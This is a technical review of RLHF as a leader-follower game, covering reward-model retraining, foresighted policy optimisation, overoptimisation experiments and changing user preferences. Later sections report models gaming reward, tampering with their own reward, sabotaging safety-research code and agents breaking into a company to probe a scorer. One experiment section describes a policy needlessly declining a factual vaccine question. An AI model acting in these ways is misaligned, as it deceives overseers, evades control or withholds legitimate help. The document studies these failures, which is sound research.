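Earlier penalty methods for reinforcement learning retrain the follower almost completely before each step of the leader. The number of inner steps depends on an accuracy chosen in advance, and running the algorithm for longer doesn't improve on that accuracy. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) instead updates everything in a single loop, at five different speeds. As in Shen and colleagues' work, the leader chooses the reward and the policy is the follower.

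Their algorithm gives the policy a bonus for randomness, measured by entropy, and gradually removes it. The bonus makes the best policy unique and the training problem better behaved. How many samples the algorithm needs depends on whether the bonus stays:

| Problem solved | Samples needed for accuracy ε | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus kept at a fixed size | About ε⁻³ | 8 times as many |
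| Bonus reduced to zero | About ε⁻¹⁰ | 1,024 times as many |

Here ε is the target for the squared norm of the leader's gradient, so the guarantee covers stationary points, not global optima. The case that needs less computation is closer to RLHF, because developers deliberately keep a KL penalty, which equals an entropy bonus plus a fixed adjustment to each response's reward.

The convergence theorem covers policies stored as tables, with one entry for each action in each state, and does not extend to the neural networks that developers use. Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model to write happy tweets, and they report that their method found a substantially better solution than comparable baselines. This result makes the approach plausible for language models.

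### Looking one step ahead

A more direct approach is to simulate some of the follower's training and differentiate through it. This is called *unrolling*. *Provably Faster Algorithms for Bilevel Optimization* (2021) uses a closely related series for the inverse Hessian:

H⁻¹ = η · [ 1 + (1 − ηH) + (1 − ηH)² + … ]

Here η is a step size and 1 stands for the identity matrix. If the reward model starts at its best fit, differentiating through K of its gradient steps gives exactly the first K terms. When H is a single number, the share of the steering term recovered is

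1 − (1 − ηH)ᴷ

With K = 1, the series reduces to η, the approximation used in Foerster and co-workers' LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"). As Fiez and colleagues write the update, the leader anticipates one gradient step by its opponent at each step, so the opponent's step size replaces the inverse Hessian. Restoring the inverse Hessian turns LOLA's gradient into the leader's total derivative.

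In the running example, the Hessian at y ≈ 3.96 is about 15.7. With η = 0.01, one step recovers about 16% of the steering term, and ten steps recover about 82%. The policy's final position also changes:

| Reward-model steps differentiated | Share recovered at y ≈ 3.96 | Resting output y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (myopic) | 0% | 3.96 | 3.14 |
| 1 (LOLA) | 16% | 3.51 | 5.05 |
| 10 | 82% | 2.52 | 9.22 |
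| 50 | Nearly 100% | 2.04 | 10.00 |
| Full refit | 100% | 1.94 | 9.99 |

One step of lookahead is a modest improvement here, but it comes to rest at y ≈ 3.51, which is neither a Nash nor a Stackelberg equilibrium. Fiez and colleagues make the same point about LOLA in general. Like one-step lookahead, relaxed FPO replaces the inverse Hessian with a constant, so it rests at the same output when its coefficient is 0.01.

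Ten steps recover less than 82% as the policy moves back towards the best output, because the Hessian is y² and so shrinks. At y ≈ 1.94, they would recover only about 32%. Fifty steps give slightly higher true utility than the full refit, because the KL penalty keeps an exact leader a little below y = 2.

Adding unrolling steps doesn't always help, because the series converges only when ηH is below 2. With η = 0.01, it diverges once y exceeds about 14, and the estimate then grows with every added step. The reward model's own training would also be unstable there. Unrolling is therefore least reliable after the policy has moved far away, which is when a correction would be most useful.

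### Earlier systems with a learned opponent

*Generative adversarial networks* (GANs) were an early test of these methods against a learned evaluator. In a GAN, a generator produces images or other samples, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. The generator learns from the discriminator's judgements, much as a policy learns from a reward model's scores.

In Fiez and colleagues' experiments, the generator led and used its total derivative. This removed the cycling that often disrupts simultaneous training, even at learning rates that could make ordinary updates cycle. They also found that simultaneous play sometimes reached points that were Stackelberg but not Nash equilibria, and that both networks performed well there. Unrolled GANs, which give the discriminator several steps for each generator update, seemed to do better than training with equal step sizes.

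These results show that leader updates can work with neural networks, at least at the scale of that time. They are weaker evidence about whether leading improves alignment. A discriminator's goal opposes the generator's, so much of the benefit came from stabilizing the dynamics. In the running example, simultaneous play with small steps is already stable but converges to the wrong point.

Model-based reinforcement learning is a closer parallel. In a 2020 formulation by Rajeswaran and co-workers, a policy maximises reward inside a learned model of the environment, while the model learns to predict the data that the policy collects. Like a reward model, this model has a fixed target, in this case the real environment, and learns about it only in the states the policy visits. Stackelberg actor-critic methods apply the leader's derivative to a policy and its critic, but the critic's target changes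 whenever the policy changes.

### When the reward model has several best fits

The formula for the steering term assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, which gives the model a single best fit. Gauthier and colleagues tested this assumption in their small neural-network simulation. They computed the Hessian at 81 checkpoints, one every 50 iterations of a 4,000-iteration run. Its smallest eigenvalue was negative at all 81 and fell as low as −10.2. A negative eigenvalue means the loss curves downwards in some direction, so the reward model was not at a strict minimum at any checkpoint.

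Yet at these same checkpoints, the steering gradients with and without the inverse Hessian had a mean cosine similarity of 0.956 and a median of 1.000. The similarity was 0.9 or lower at six of the 81 checkpoints. The ratio of the two gradients' lengths also stayed fairly steady, typically varying by a factor of about 1.4.

But both calculations were made where the formula's assumptions fail, so their agreement doesn't show that either gives the leader's true gradient. To check, one could change the policy slightly, retrain the reward model fully and measure how the policy's reward changes.

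Gauthier and colleagues also tried adding a constant to the Hessian's diagonal before inverting it, and a constant of 1 raised the similarity to 0.999. Some of this rise is automatic, because a large enough constant makes any Hessian behave like a multiple of the identity. Adding 1 also leaves an eigenvalue of −10.2 negative.

The effect of having multiple fits depends on how they differ. Reordering the hidden units of a neural network is harmless because it changes the parameters but not the scores. If the model is trained on grades and includes an unpenalised constant b, its average score equals the average grade at every fit where the loss has zero slope, so the leading policy's payoff is the same whichever of these fits training finds.

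Comparisons, by contrast, do not determine b, so the leader's payoff is undefined without a further rule for choosing it. The rule could be a penalty on large parameters or a requirement that the reference policy's average score be zero. These two rules can give the leader different objectives, so the choice between them is part of the game's definition.

### Optimistic and pessimistic leaders

The strong and weak versions of the Stackelberg equilibrium can also differ when the follower has several best replies. In the strong, or *optimistic*, version, the leader assumes the follower will choose the one that is best for the leader, while in the weak, or *pessimistic*, version, the leader assumes the follower will choose the worst one for the leader.

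Suppose that a reward designer leads and its reward model gives the same score to a correct answer, worth 10 to the designer, and a flattering one, worth 0. With no KL penalty, the policy is indifferent between them:

| Tie-breaking rule | Policy's reply | Designer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Correct answer | 10 |
| Pessimistic | Flattering answer | 0 |
| Maximum entropy | Each answer half the time | 5 |

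Papers differ in how they treat a follower with several best replies. Fiez and colleagues define the Stackelberg equilibrium pessimistically, using the leader's cost under the best reply that is worst for the leader. Shen and colleagues minimise over both players' variables, which is optimistic. Zeng and colleagues select the maximum-entropy policy, and prove that it is unique and that their algorithm's shrinking bonus leads to it.

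The leader's guarantee of doing at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium also depends on this choice. Fiez and colleagues state it only for followers that always have exactly one best reply. If the designer in the example cannot change the tied scores, giving correct answers is a Nash equilibrium worth 10 to the designer, but a pessimistic designer is guaranteed only 0. If the designer can raise the correct answer's score slightly, the tie disappears and all three rules predict 10. A pessimistic designer who also wants the smallest possible bonus has no exact solution, because any positive bonus could be made smaller.

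The pessimistic version seems more appropriate for safety, because the designers don't control which of several equally good fits or policies training will find. The optimistic version is easier to optimise, but its prediction may hold only if training happens to find a favourable one.

Gradient methods implement neither version. They follow whichever reply the follower currently occupies. An example from Jin and colleagues makes the danger concrete, with the leader minimising and the follower maximising

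f(p, q) = 0.2pq − cos(q)

If q is limited to between −2π and 2π, the follower has two equally good replies to p = 0, q = −π and q = π, and f is 1 at both. If the follower is at π, the leader's gradient step lowers p. At p = −0.5, a follower that adapts only by small steps stays near π, and f falls to 0.69. A follower that searched the whole range would switch to a reply near −π, and f would rise to 1.32, so the leader's apparent gain exists only because the follower is stuck near π.

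The same could happen when developers retrain a reward model from its previous weights. The policy might gain from a poor fit that gradient steps don't escape, even though a fresh training run would find a better fit. If the reward model is fit to grades and has a free constant, the policy's average reward would still be accurate, but errors in the scores of individual responses could misdirect the policy's next update. Retraining from several random starts and comparing the scores would reveal this.

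Developers can also make the best fit unique by training only part of the reward model. In their language-model experiment, Gauthier and colleagues freeze the network and train only its final linear layer. The Bradley-Terry loss is then convex, and adding a penalty on large weights would leave a single best fit. However, this makes the reward model less flexible, so it is more likely that no setting of its parameters represents true utility.

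## What experiments with retrained reward models show

The policy-leader view predicts that ordinary iterative RLHF will end far from the best outputs even if developers keep retraining the reward model, and that adding the steering term will prevent this. Simulations support the first prediction when the reward model is small and trains only on recent outputs, though a larger reward model or more complete data also prevents the failure. The evidence for the second prediction is weaker because the best-performing version of foresighted policy optimization (FPO) uses the true utility.

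### Simulations in which ordinary training fails

Gauthier and colleagues first ran the 50-coordinate simulation that the running example is based on. The best output has a value of 2 on three "signal" coordinates and zero on the other 47, which are noise. The linear reward model starts with weights near 1 on the signal coordinates and random weights of about 0.1 on the rest. Over 300 rounds, the ordinary policy kept moving further into the noise coordinates and its true utility fell, while relaxed FPO ended close to the best output.

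In each round, the reward model gets one grade for one output, which isn't enough to show which coordinates affected the grade. In an idealised version of the process, Gauthier and colleagues prove that the policy never leaves the line set by the reward model's starting weights, so the noise grows in proportion to the signal. Varied outputs would let the reward model distinguish signal from noise. The test is therefore about as hard as possible for ordinary RLHF, but very easy for relaxed FPO, whose correction makes the policy's objective almost equal to true utility here.

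In a second, less extreme simulation, outputs have ten coordinates, the policy samples around its average output, and the reward model is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy takes 15 gradient steps and the reward model trains on a buffer of the 50 latest outputs, five of them new. The ordinary policy approached the best output at first but then moved away from it, while relaxed FPO came close and stayed there. The pattern held over five random seeds.

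Gauthier and colleagues then varied the reward model's size and the amount of data it kept, again with five seeds:

| Hidden layers | Past outputs kept | Result of ordinary RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Two of 32 units | 1, 50 or 500 | No consistent improvement from a larger buffer |
| Two of 32 units | All | Approaches the best output |
| Two of 256 units | 50 | Failure largely disappears |

The larger network has about 69,000 parameters and the smaller one has 1,400. A buffer of 500 outputs covers only the last 100 rounds. The policy's exploration shrinks steeply during training, so late in the run those 500 outputs probably lie close together. The full history grows to 20,000 outputs and still includes the grades from when the policy was near its best.

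Keeping all past outputs helps only if the reward model is flexible enough to fit them. In the running example, suppose the straight line trains on every past output with equal weight. Once the policy settles, its outputs at that point come to dominate the history, so the line ends up fitting that point alone. The resting points are therefore still y ≈ 3.96 and y ≈ −1.33. The neural network did better with the same kind of data because it can fit a curve.

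These variations used only ordinary RLHF, so they don't show whether FPO adds anything once the reward model is large or keeps all its data. The theory predicts that it would add little, because the steering term shrinks in both cases.

### The language-model test

For a more realistic test, Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, for 500 rounds, each with one prompt. In every round, the policy generated eight responses of at most 32 tokens. Ordinary RLHF picked the response with the highest reward and trained the policy to make it more likely. FPO added its correction to the reward before picking. The reward model was a pretrained network, and only its final layer kept learning, from comparisons between the chosen response and a reference response.

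The evaluator was a frozen copy of the same Llama model. It graded a response by the probability it assigned to the text, which does not measure whether the response is true. The grade was 5 minus the average negative log-probability of a token, with limits on extreme values. A response whose tokens have a typical probability of 50% gets 4.31, and one with a typical probability of 10% gets 2.70. The evaluator would choose the first in five out of six comparisons.

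After training, each policy answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tend to draw out common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the answers without knowing which policy wrote them:

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against ordinary RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
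| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

Relaxed FPO's lead is too large to be chance variation between questions. But its correction uses the evaluator's preference for all eight candidates (4,000 in total), while ordinary RLHF gets a preference only for the response it has already chosen (500 in total). Part of the gain may come from having eight times as many labels.

The choice of evaluator offers another explanation. Relaxed FPO usually favours responses to which the frozen Llama, the policy's starting model, assigns high probability. The correction therefore acts much like a KL penalty. In the test, ordinary RLHF had no explicit penalty of this kind and was restrained only by choosing among the policy's own responses. A policy that drifts less from its starting model may keep more of its original accuracy, whether or not its training method accounts for retraining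 of the reward model.

The judge's instructions may also have helped relaxed FPO, because they included a penalty for confident falsehoods but didn't mention unhelpful refusals. Relaxed FPO declines to answer in four of the ten examples that Gauthier and colleagues print. In one, it declines to say which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, although the ordinary policy had correctly answered that none do.

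Lookahead FPO is the fairer test because it needs no extra labels. Its lead over ordinary RLHF has a p-value of 0.029 on a one-sided test, which checks only whether lookahead is better, and about 0.057 on a two-sided test, which also allows for lookahead being worse. Neither p-value covers the variation between training runs, and each method was run only once. An improvement of this size could be real, but a second run might reverse it.

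Lookahead's estimate of overconfidence, taken from the latest change in scores, is more convincing. Gauthier and colleagues compared its sign with the sign of the true error for 3,649 candidates, and the two agreed 92.7% of the time. Agreement was 99.6% for the larger half of the errors. Always guessing the same sign can't explain this, because agreement is 92.9% when overrated and underrated responses count equally. However, the reward model was still changing throughout this short run, so the results don't cover the points where it stops changing and lookahead loses its signal.

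An accurate estimate also doesn't prove that foresight caused the improvement. The lookahead correction changed the chosen response in 224 of the 500 rounds, each time to one with a lower reward. Choosing lower-reward responses is enough to reduce how much the learner exploits the reward model's errors, so even random changes to the choice might have helped somewhat.

An earlier version of the paper, from May 2026, used a simpler penalty instead of lookahead. It penalized every response to which the reward model's parameters are highly sensitive, whether the model overrates or underrates that response. With Llama-3.3-70B as judge, this method won 140 comparisons against ordinary RLHF and lost 135, so changing the selection was apparently not enough to help much there. Relaxed FPO won 56.6% under the same judge, so its advantage doesn't depend on one judge, though the size of that advantage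 may.

The win rates compare finished policies with one another, so they don't show whether ordinary training made the policy worse over time. Tracking the evaluator's average grade through the 500 rounds would test that directly.

### An explanation that needs no loop

Reward hacking also occurs when nobody retrains the reward model. The policy improves for a while, then its true quality falls while its reward keeps rising, a pattern called *overoptimisation*. The usual static explanation is that strong optimisation finds unfamiliar outputs that the reward model scores inaccurately.

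Researchers usually study overoptimisation with a *gold* reward model, a large model that stands in for human evaluators and labels the data for a smaller one. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) report that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier used this set-up and found that overoptimisation persisted with a fixed reward model, but that a larger reward model and more training data both reduced it.

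These same two changes fixed ordinary RLHF in the neural-network simulation, so those results can't show whether a failure comes from the policy's influence on retraining or from a shortage of capacity and data.

### Overoptimisation across four rounds of retraining

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) give a better test of the first prediction by retraining the reward model without any foresight. They trained a language model with 410 million parameters over four rounds. In each round, they collected comparisons of the current policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model from the same starting checkpoint, and optimised the policy for 6,000 steps. The reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the gold model had 7 billion. Most results are averages over eight random seeds.

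Retraining the reward model narrowed the gap between the learned reward and the gold reward from round to round, although most methods gained little after the third. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting model passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even beyond that point for policies that restarted from the original model. Some overoptimisation remained with every method.

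The arrangement closest to the follower in the policy-leader game trains the reward model only on the latest comparisons. It too did much better in the fourth round than in the first. If retraining on the policy's own outputs generally reinforced the reward model's errors, performance should have declined. It may have improved because the reward model was flexible enough to correct those errors.

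Wolf and colleagues got the best results by keeping all comparisons. By the fourth round, this gives the reward model four times as much data as using only the latest comparisons, so either the amount or the variety could explain the gain. They also tried a mixture of old and new comparisons at the original size. It did only slightly better than the latest data alone, which suggests that the amount mattered more. The mixture reduces the current policy's influence on the fit as much as full retention does, so its small gain favours the static explanation.

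Resetting the policy to the original model at the start of each round was the most reliable choice. When each round instead continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting partway between the old and new policies gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most didn't recover.

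Gauthier and colleagues' simulations also continue from the latest policy, so this failure looks like alignment collapse. Wolf and colleagues attribute it to lost randomness, arguing that after long optimisation the policy's responses vary too little for a better reward model to redirect it. The two explanations suggest different remedies. Resetting the policy restores its variety but leaves its updates myopic, and in these experiments resetting was enough to avoid the worst results.

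Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of learned and gold rewards, which revealed part of the problem that the average scores hide. In every round, the two distributions diverged again once the policy had changed a lot from its starting model. The gold model is frozen, so the study can't show what happens when a policy influences its evaluators.

### Remedies without foresight

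Developers can also change which data they emphasise when training the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues describe the method in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) as importance weighting, which gives a stored comparison more weight if the current policy is more likely than the old one to produce its responses. If the current policy is three times as likely as the old one to write each of the two responses, the comparison gets nine times the weight.

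Importance weighting makes old data resemble a fresh sample from the current policy, which brings the reward model closer to the follower in the game. In the running example, a line fitted mostly to data near the current output has almost the same slope as one fitted to new labels there, so the policy would still settle near y = 3.96. The method therefore corrects for outdated data, but not for a reward model that is too rigid. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen et al., 2026) analyses the same coupling between a policy's outputs and its preference data over many rounds.

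Wolf and colleagues also tried three ways of combining the reward models from all rounds: averaging their scores, averaging their parameters, and taking the lowest score. With 70 million parameters, averaging did no better than using the latest reward model. With 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to the results of keeping all the data. The other remedies thus worked better at the larger size, and whether FPO does too would also need checking.

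*Gradient regularisation* changes the policy that training produces without changing the reward model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, subtract a multiple of the squared length of the policy's gradient from the training objective. This steers training towards flat maxima, where small changes to the policy barely change the reward.

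They reason that true quality should differ little between similar responses, so a learned reward that differs sharply between them must be wrong about at least some of these comparisons. If true utility can differ by at most 0.5 between two similar responses, but the reward model separates a tenth of the pairs by more than 2, their theorem implies that the model's average Bradley-Terry loss is at least 0.013 above the minimum. Avoiding sharp maxima in the learned reward removes this source of error.

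In one experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, a model with half a billion parameters learned to solve school mathematics problems, and a larger language model that had the correct answers judged its work. Without regularisation, the policy's gradient grew as it began to exploit the judge, and its true score collapsed. Regularisation prevented this. They also report that, in RLHF, regularisation gave higher win rates than a KL penalty, with a GPT model as judge.

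The reward stays fixed during this training, so the improvement can't come from anticipating a refit. The theory assumes continuous outputs with normally distributed noise, and Ackermann and colleagues note that it doesn't rule out a maximum that is flat but wrong. The running example has one at y ≈ 3.96, where the ordinary gradient is already zero, so a penalty on the gradient's size doesn't move the policy.

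### What the static explanation leaves out

Most of the published results fit both explanations:

| Result | Static explanation | Explanation from the policy's influence |
|---|---|---|
| A larger reward model helps | It makes smaller errors | Its fit shifts less when the policy changes |
| Keeping all data helps | It covers more kinds of output | The current policy affects the fit less |
| Repeated retraining helps | New labels correct the errors being exploited | Expected only if the reward model is flexible enough |
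| Relaxed FPO wins | It uses more labels and stays near the starting model | It anticipates the refit |
| Lookahead FPO wins slightly | It optimises the reward less strongly | It avoids scores that are about to fall |
| Gradient regularisation helps | It avoids sharp errors in a fixed reward | None, because nothing is refitted |

The policy-leader view's one distinctive prediction is that, at a bad resting point in the game, the reward model can be right about the policy's current outputs but wrong about the direction in which they should change. The line at y ≈ 3.96 in the running example is wrong in this way. A static shortage of data instead makes the reward model wrong about the current outputs themselves.

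Researchers could look for this pattern in a language model after many rounds of retraining by comparing the reward model's error on current responses with its error on slightly altered ones. A small error on the current responses and a consistent error on the altered ones would be evidence for the game-theoretic explanation. If both errors were large, the reward model would instead need more data.

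### Comparing foresight with more data and a larger model

The language-model test could separate the remedies if it gave each of them the same resources. Using its 500 prompts and eight candidates per prompt, a fuller comparison would include these conditions:

| Condition | Labels for policy responses | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 500 | The baseline |
| Ordinary RLHF, keeping all past comparisons | 500 | Data retention |
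| Ordinary RLHF, training the whole reward model | 500 | Capacity |
| Ordinary RLHF, with labels for all eight candidates | 4,000 | More data |
| Relaxed FPO, with retraining | 4,000 | Labels and foresight together |
| Relaxed FPO, with a frozen reward model | 4,000 | Labels without foresight |
| Lookahead FPO | 500 | Foresight without extra labels |
| Lookahead FPO, with corrections shuffled among candidates | 500 | Weaker optimisation alone |

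The frozen condition is the most informative for relaxed FPO. The learner cannot influence a frozen reward model, so any gain over ordinary RLHF with the same frozen model must come from the labels. Only the additional gain under retraining could count as foresight, and it would also have to exceed what ordinary RLHF achieves with all 4,000 labels. For lookahead, the shuffled condition keeps the size of the corrections but removes their connection to particular responses.

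Each condition needs several training runs, and the evaluator should not be a copy of the starting policy. If lookahead's true win rate is 54.6%, reliably distinguishing it from 50% takes about 900 comparisons that don't end in a tie. At the published rate of ties, that requires roughly 1,700 questions, twice as many as TruthfulQA contains.

FPO should then also be tested with the larger reward model and the full history. If its lead disappears, developers who can use either one have little reason to add foresight, which would be useful only for qualities that no feasible reward model can represent. If the lead survives with equal compute, better reward modelling alone can't explain it.

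## Kinds of reward influence the games leave out

The comparisons between myopic and foresighted training all rest on one kind of game. In Gauthier and colleagues' version, true utility never changes, and the labels depend only on the responses being judged. The policy can influence the reward model only by supplying its training data. The two players have separate parameters, and the analysis treats each as optimising its own objective.

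Any of these assumptions can fail in real training. The assumption about labels is the easiest to drop, and the flattery example drops it by letting the recorded grade differ from the true utility. Dropping the others requires larger changes to the game, and in some cases the extended game no longer predicts anything useful.

### When the evaluator's preferences change

Even a game with misleading grades has a fixed true utility to compare them with. But people's preferences change, and a system that they talk to every day may be one of the causes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, which has five parts:

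- the possible states of the world, s
- the possible *cognitive states* of the person, ψ, which cover anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions
- the actions available to the AI system, a
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of the next s and the next ψ from the current s, ψ and a
- a reward function R(·; ψ) for each cognitive state

An ordinary Markov decision process has a single reward function. Here an action can change ψ, and the same event can have different rewards in different cognitive states. The change in preferences causes no difficulty if one policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the process *normatively ambiguous*.

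In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He initially rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at +100. Over three steps the ratings add up to +100, so a system that maximises their total will convert him. They point out that the same numbers could describe an influence that most people would welcome. The mathematics alone therefore can't always determine which of Bob's preferences should count.

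The running example can be extended in the same way. Suppose that users get used to the answers they receive, so that the top of the utility hill moves 80% of the way from y = 2 to whatever output the policy settles on. The evaluator honestly reports the new preferences, and the reward model is still a line through the origin. New calculations give these results:

| Policy | Output y | New top of the hill | Utility by original preferences | Utility by new preferences |
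|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 6.32 | 5.46 | 0.04 | 7.99 |
| Foresighted | 1.09 | 1.27 | 7.78 | 9.90 |

The foresighted policy shifts users' preferences towards less assertive answers because the KL penalty is smaller there. The myopic policy is not rewarded for changing preferences, but it changes them far more because they follow the policy as it overshoots. Foresight does better than myopia by either standard, but utility measured by the original preferences is still only 7.78, compared with 9.99 when preferences are fixed. Whether this drop is a loss depends on which preferences count.

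### Eight objectives for a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which preferences should judge the system's behaviour:

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Rewards shifting people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Ignores any earlier objection to the influence |
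| Initial reward | Those the person started with | Can prevent legitimate changes of mind |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Can't credit improvements on that course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at that step, with no influence on their course allowed | Often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those at that step, with later rewards ignored | Permits influence that pays at once, and limits capability |
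| Privileged reward | One set that the designers choose | Requires a contested choice, and can still reward influence |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often leaves only inaction |

Even when a system is scored by a person's initial preferences, it can have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although that life scores −10 per step under his later preferences.

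Initial preferences can also become locked in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when developers learn his reward function, the best policy keeps him one. Retraining the reward model may not help, because Bob will report the same preference.

ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, is the most cautious. It accepts a policy only if the policy scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reachable reward function. From the accepted policies, it picks one that no other improves on for one reward function without doing worse for another. This allows influence that all of a person's possible selves would endorse, such as good teaching. Under Bob's original preferences, any exposure to conspiracy theories is worse than doing nothing, so the system must do nothing.

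The comparison also makes it harder to choose between myopia and foresight. For processes with two cognitive states and a one-way switch between them, Carroll and colleagues prove that real-time reward favours the switch over a long enough horizon if the new state allows a higher average reward. But a longer horizon can also discourage influence. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes users distrust later recommendations, so only a system with a short horizon would choose it.

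Any of the eight objectives could replace true utility in a leader-follower game, so the mathematics extends to changing preferences. However, the designers must choose an objective before they can use the game to judge which policy is better aligned. Carroll and colleagues reach this conclusion while assuming that the person's reward functions, and how they change, are fully known, so better data about users would not remove the problem.

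### Interference with the scoring process

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classifies interference as exploitation of the environment, which includes altering the tests, logs or tools used for scoring.

One can add interference to the game by giving the policy an action that sets the reward model's weight directly. Suppose the policy in the running example can set w to any value up to 10. It then chooses w = 10 and y = 50, which gives it a payoff of 250, compared with 9.61 for an honest leader. The true utility is practically zero, and the reward model's objective no longer matters. The extended game predicts only that an optimal policy will interfere whenever it gains more than it loses by doing so. Experiments are needed to measure how often trained systems do this.

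*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) gave early evidence that exploiting a judge can generalise to interfering with the score. Denison and co-workers at Anthropic trained language models on a series of tasks whose scoring could be exploited, beginning with political flattery, and then tested whether a model would alter its own reward, which it had never been trained to do. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, while a model without this training never did so in 100,000 trials. Training the model to stop the milder exploitation reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it. The tasks were artificial and the rate of tampering was low.

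*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, used coding tasks from the company's real training. As the model learned to get credit without solving the tasks, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. In one, it tried to sabotage software for safety research in 12% of runs. The researchers had given the model information about cheating beforehand, so the study is better evidence of what happens after a model learns to cheat than of how often models discover cheating unaided.

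METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined an actual incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). During a cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less in stealing the answers. This shows that agents can go well outside their task to learn about a scorer, a possibility that a game restricted to training data leaves out. It is not evidence that the agents changed a reward model or their own training.

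### One model as both policy and judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and co-workers at Meta used a single model to write several responses to each prompt and grade them. They then trained it with direct preference optimization to prefer its highest-graded response to its lowest-graded one, and the updated model graded the next round of responses.

Over three rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard benchmark rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, and its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7% of pairs. But its answers also became more than twice as long, and the benchmark's judge was another language model. Part of the measured gain may therefore reflect a preference for longer answers that the model and the benchmark's judge share.

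With shared parameters, θ and φ are the same numbers. No separate follower refits itself to accurate labels, and so the main argument for foresight disappears. The full gradient of J(θ, θ) is

∂J/∂θ + ∂J/∂φ, with φ = θ

The added term measures how much the policy's score would rise if the judge became more generous. In the running example, a policy that could follow this gradient would raise both w and y without limit, just as it would if it could interfere with the score directly.

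Self-rewarding training avoids this by fixing the grades before each update. It also uses only the ranking of responses to the same prompt, so grading them all more generously has no effect. But each update still changes the next round's judge, even if it was meant only to improve the answers. One could describe this as a game between successive versions of the model, where each version grades the responses that train the next. Without a source of accurate labels from outside, nothing in this game favours true utility.

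*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat et al., 2025) illustrates the danger with a model rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers to mathematics problems. At first this worked about as well as training on correct answers, but with longer training the model learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were right. If a model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, for instance, the majority is usually wrong, so training makes the wrong answer more common.

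*Cooper* (2025) trains the policy and reward model together but keeps their parameters separate. It uses a rule-based checker to identify correct answers for the reward model's training data, which gives the reward model a standard that the policy can't change. The reported improvement in average accuracy was small, at 0.54% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Wang, Tian and colleagues argue more broadly that a policy and its evaluator often end up with the same blind spots as they adapt to each other. This argument fits self-training without outside labels, but it is less convincing as a general account of retraining, because new labels from a separate gold model helped in the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues.

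### Whether the policy has to be an optimiser

Alex Turner's essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) challenges how these models describe the policy. In policy-gradient training, reward determines how strongly an update reinforces the computations that produced a response. The policy need not represent the reward or try to increase it. Turner compares reward to a chisel that shapes the network. On this view, if an agent never tries to seize control of its reward, training will not reinforce doing so, however large the reward would have been.

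Defenders of the games can accept all of this and still use a best response to describe where an optimisation procedure converges, much as biologists apply game theory to animals that do no calculation. If training reinforces higher-scoring behaviour, the policy may end up near the equilibrium whatever happens inside the network.

This reply works only if the policy produces the relevant behaviour often enough during training. Suppose a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a response that interferes with its score, and this response earns 3 more units of reward than any other. With β = 0.2, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the odds of that response by e¹⁵, which raises its probability to about 77%. But in a training run of 10,000 responses, it has only a 1% chance of appearing at all. The equilibrium is therefore a poor forecast for that run, and Turner's point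 about exploration is correct.

The games also give little information about how a policy will behave outside training. A policy that learned to pursue high scores and one that learned to carry out its task could behave identically on every training prompt. They would then be at the same equilibrium, but they could act very differently once deployed.

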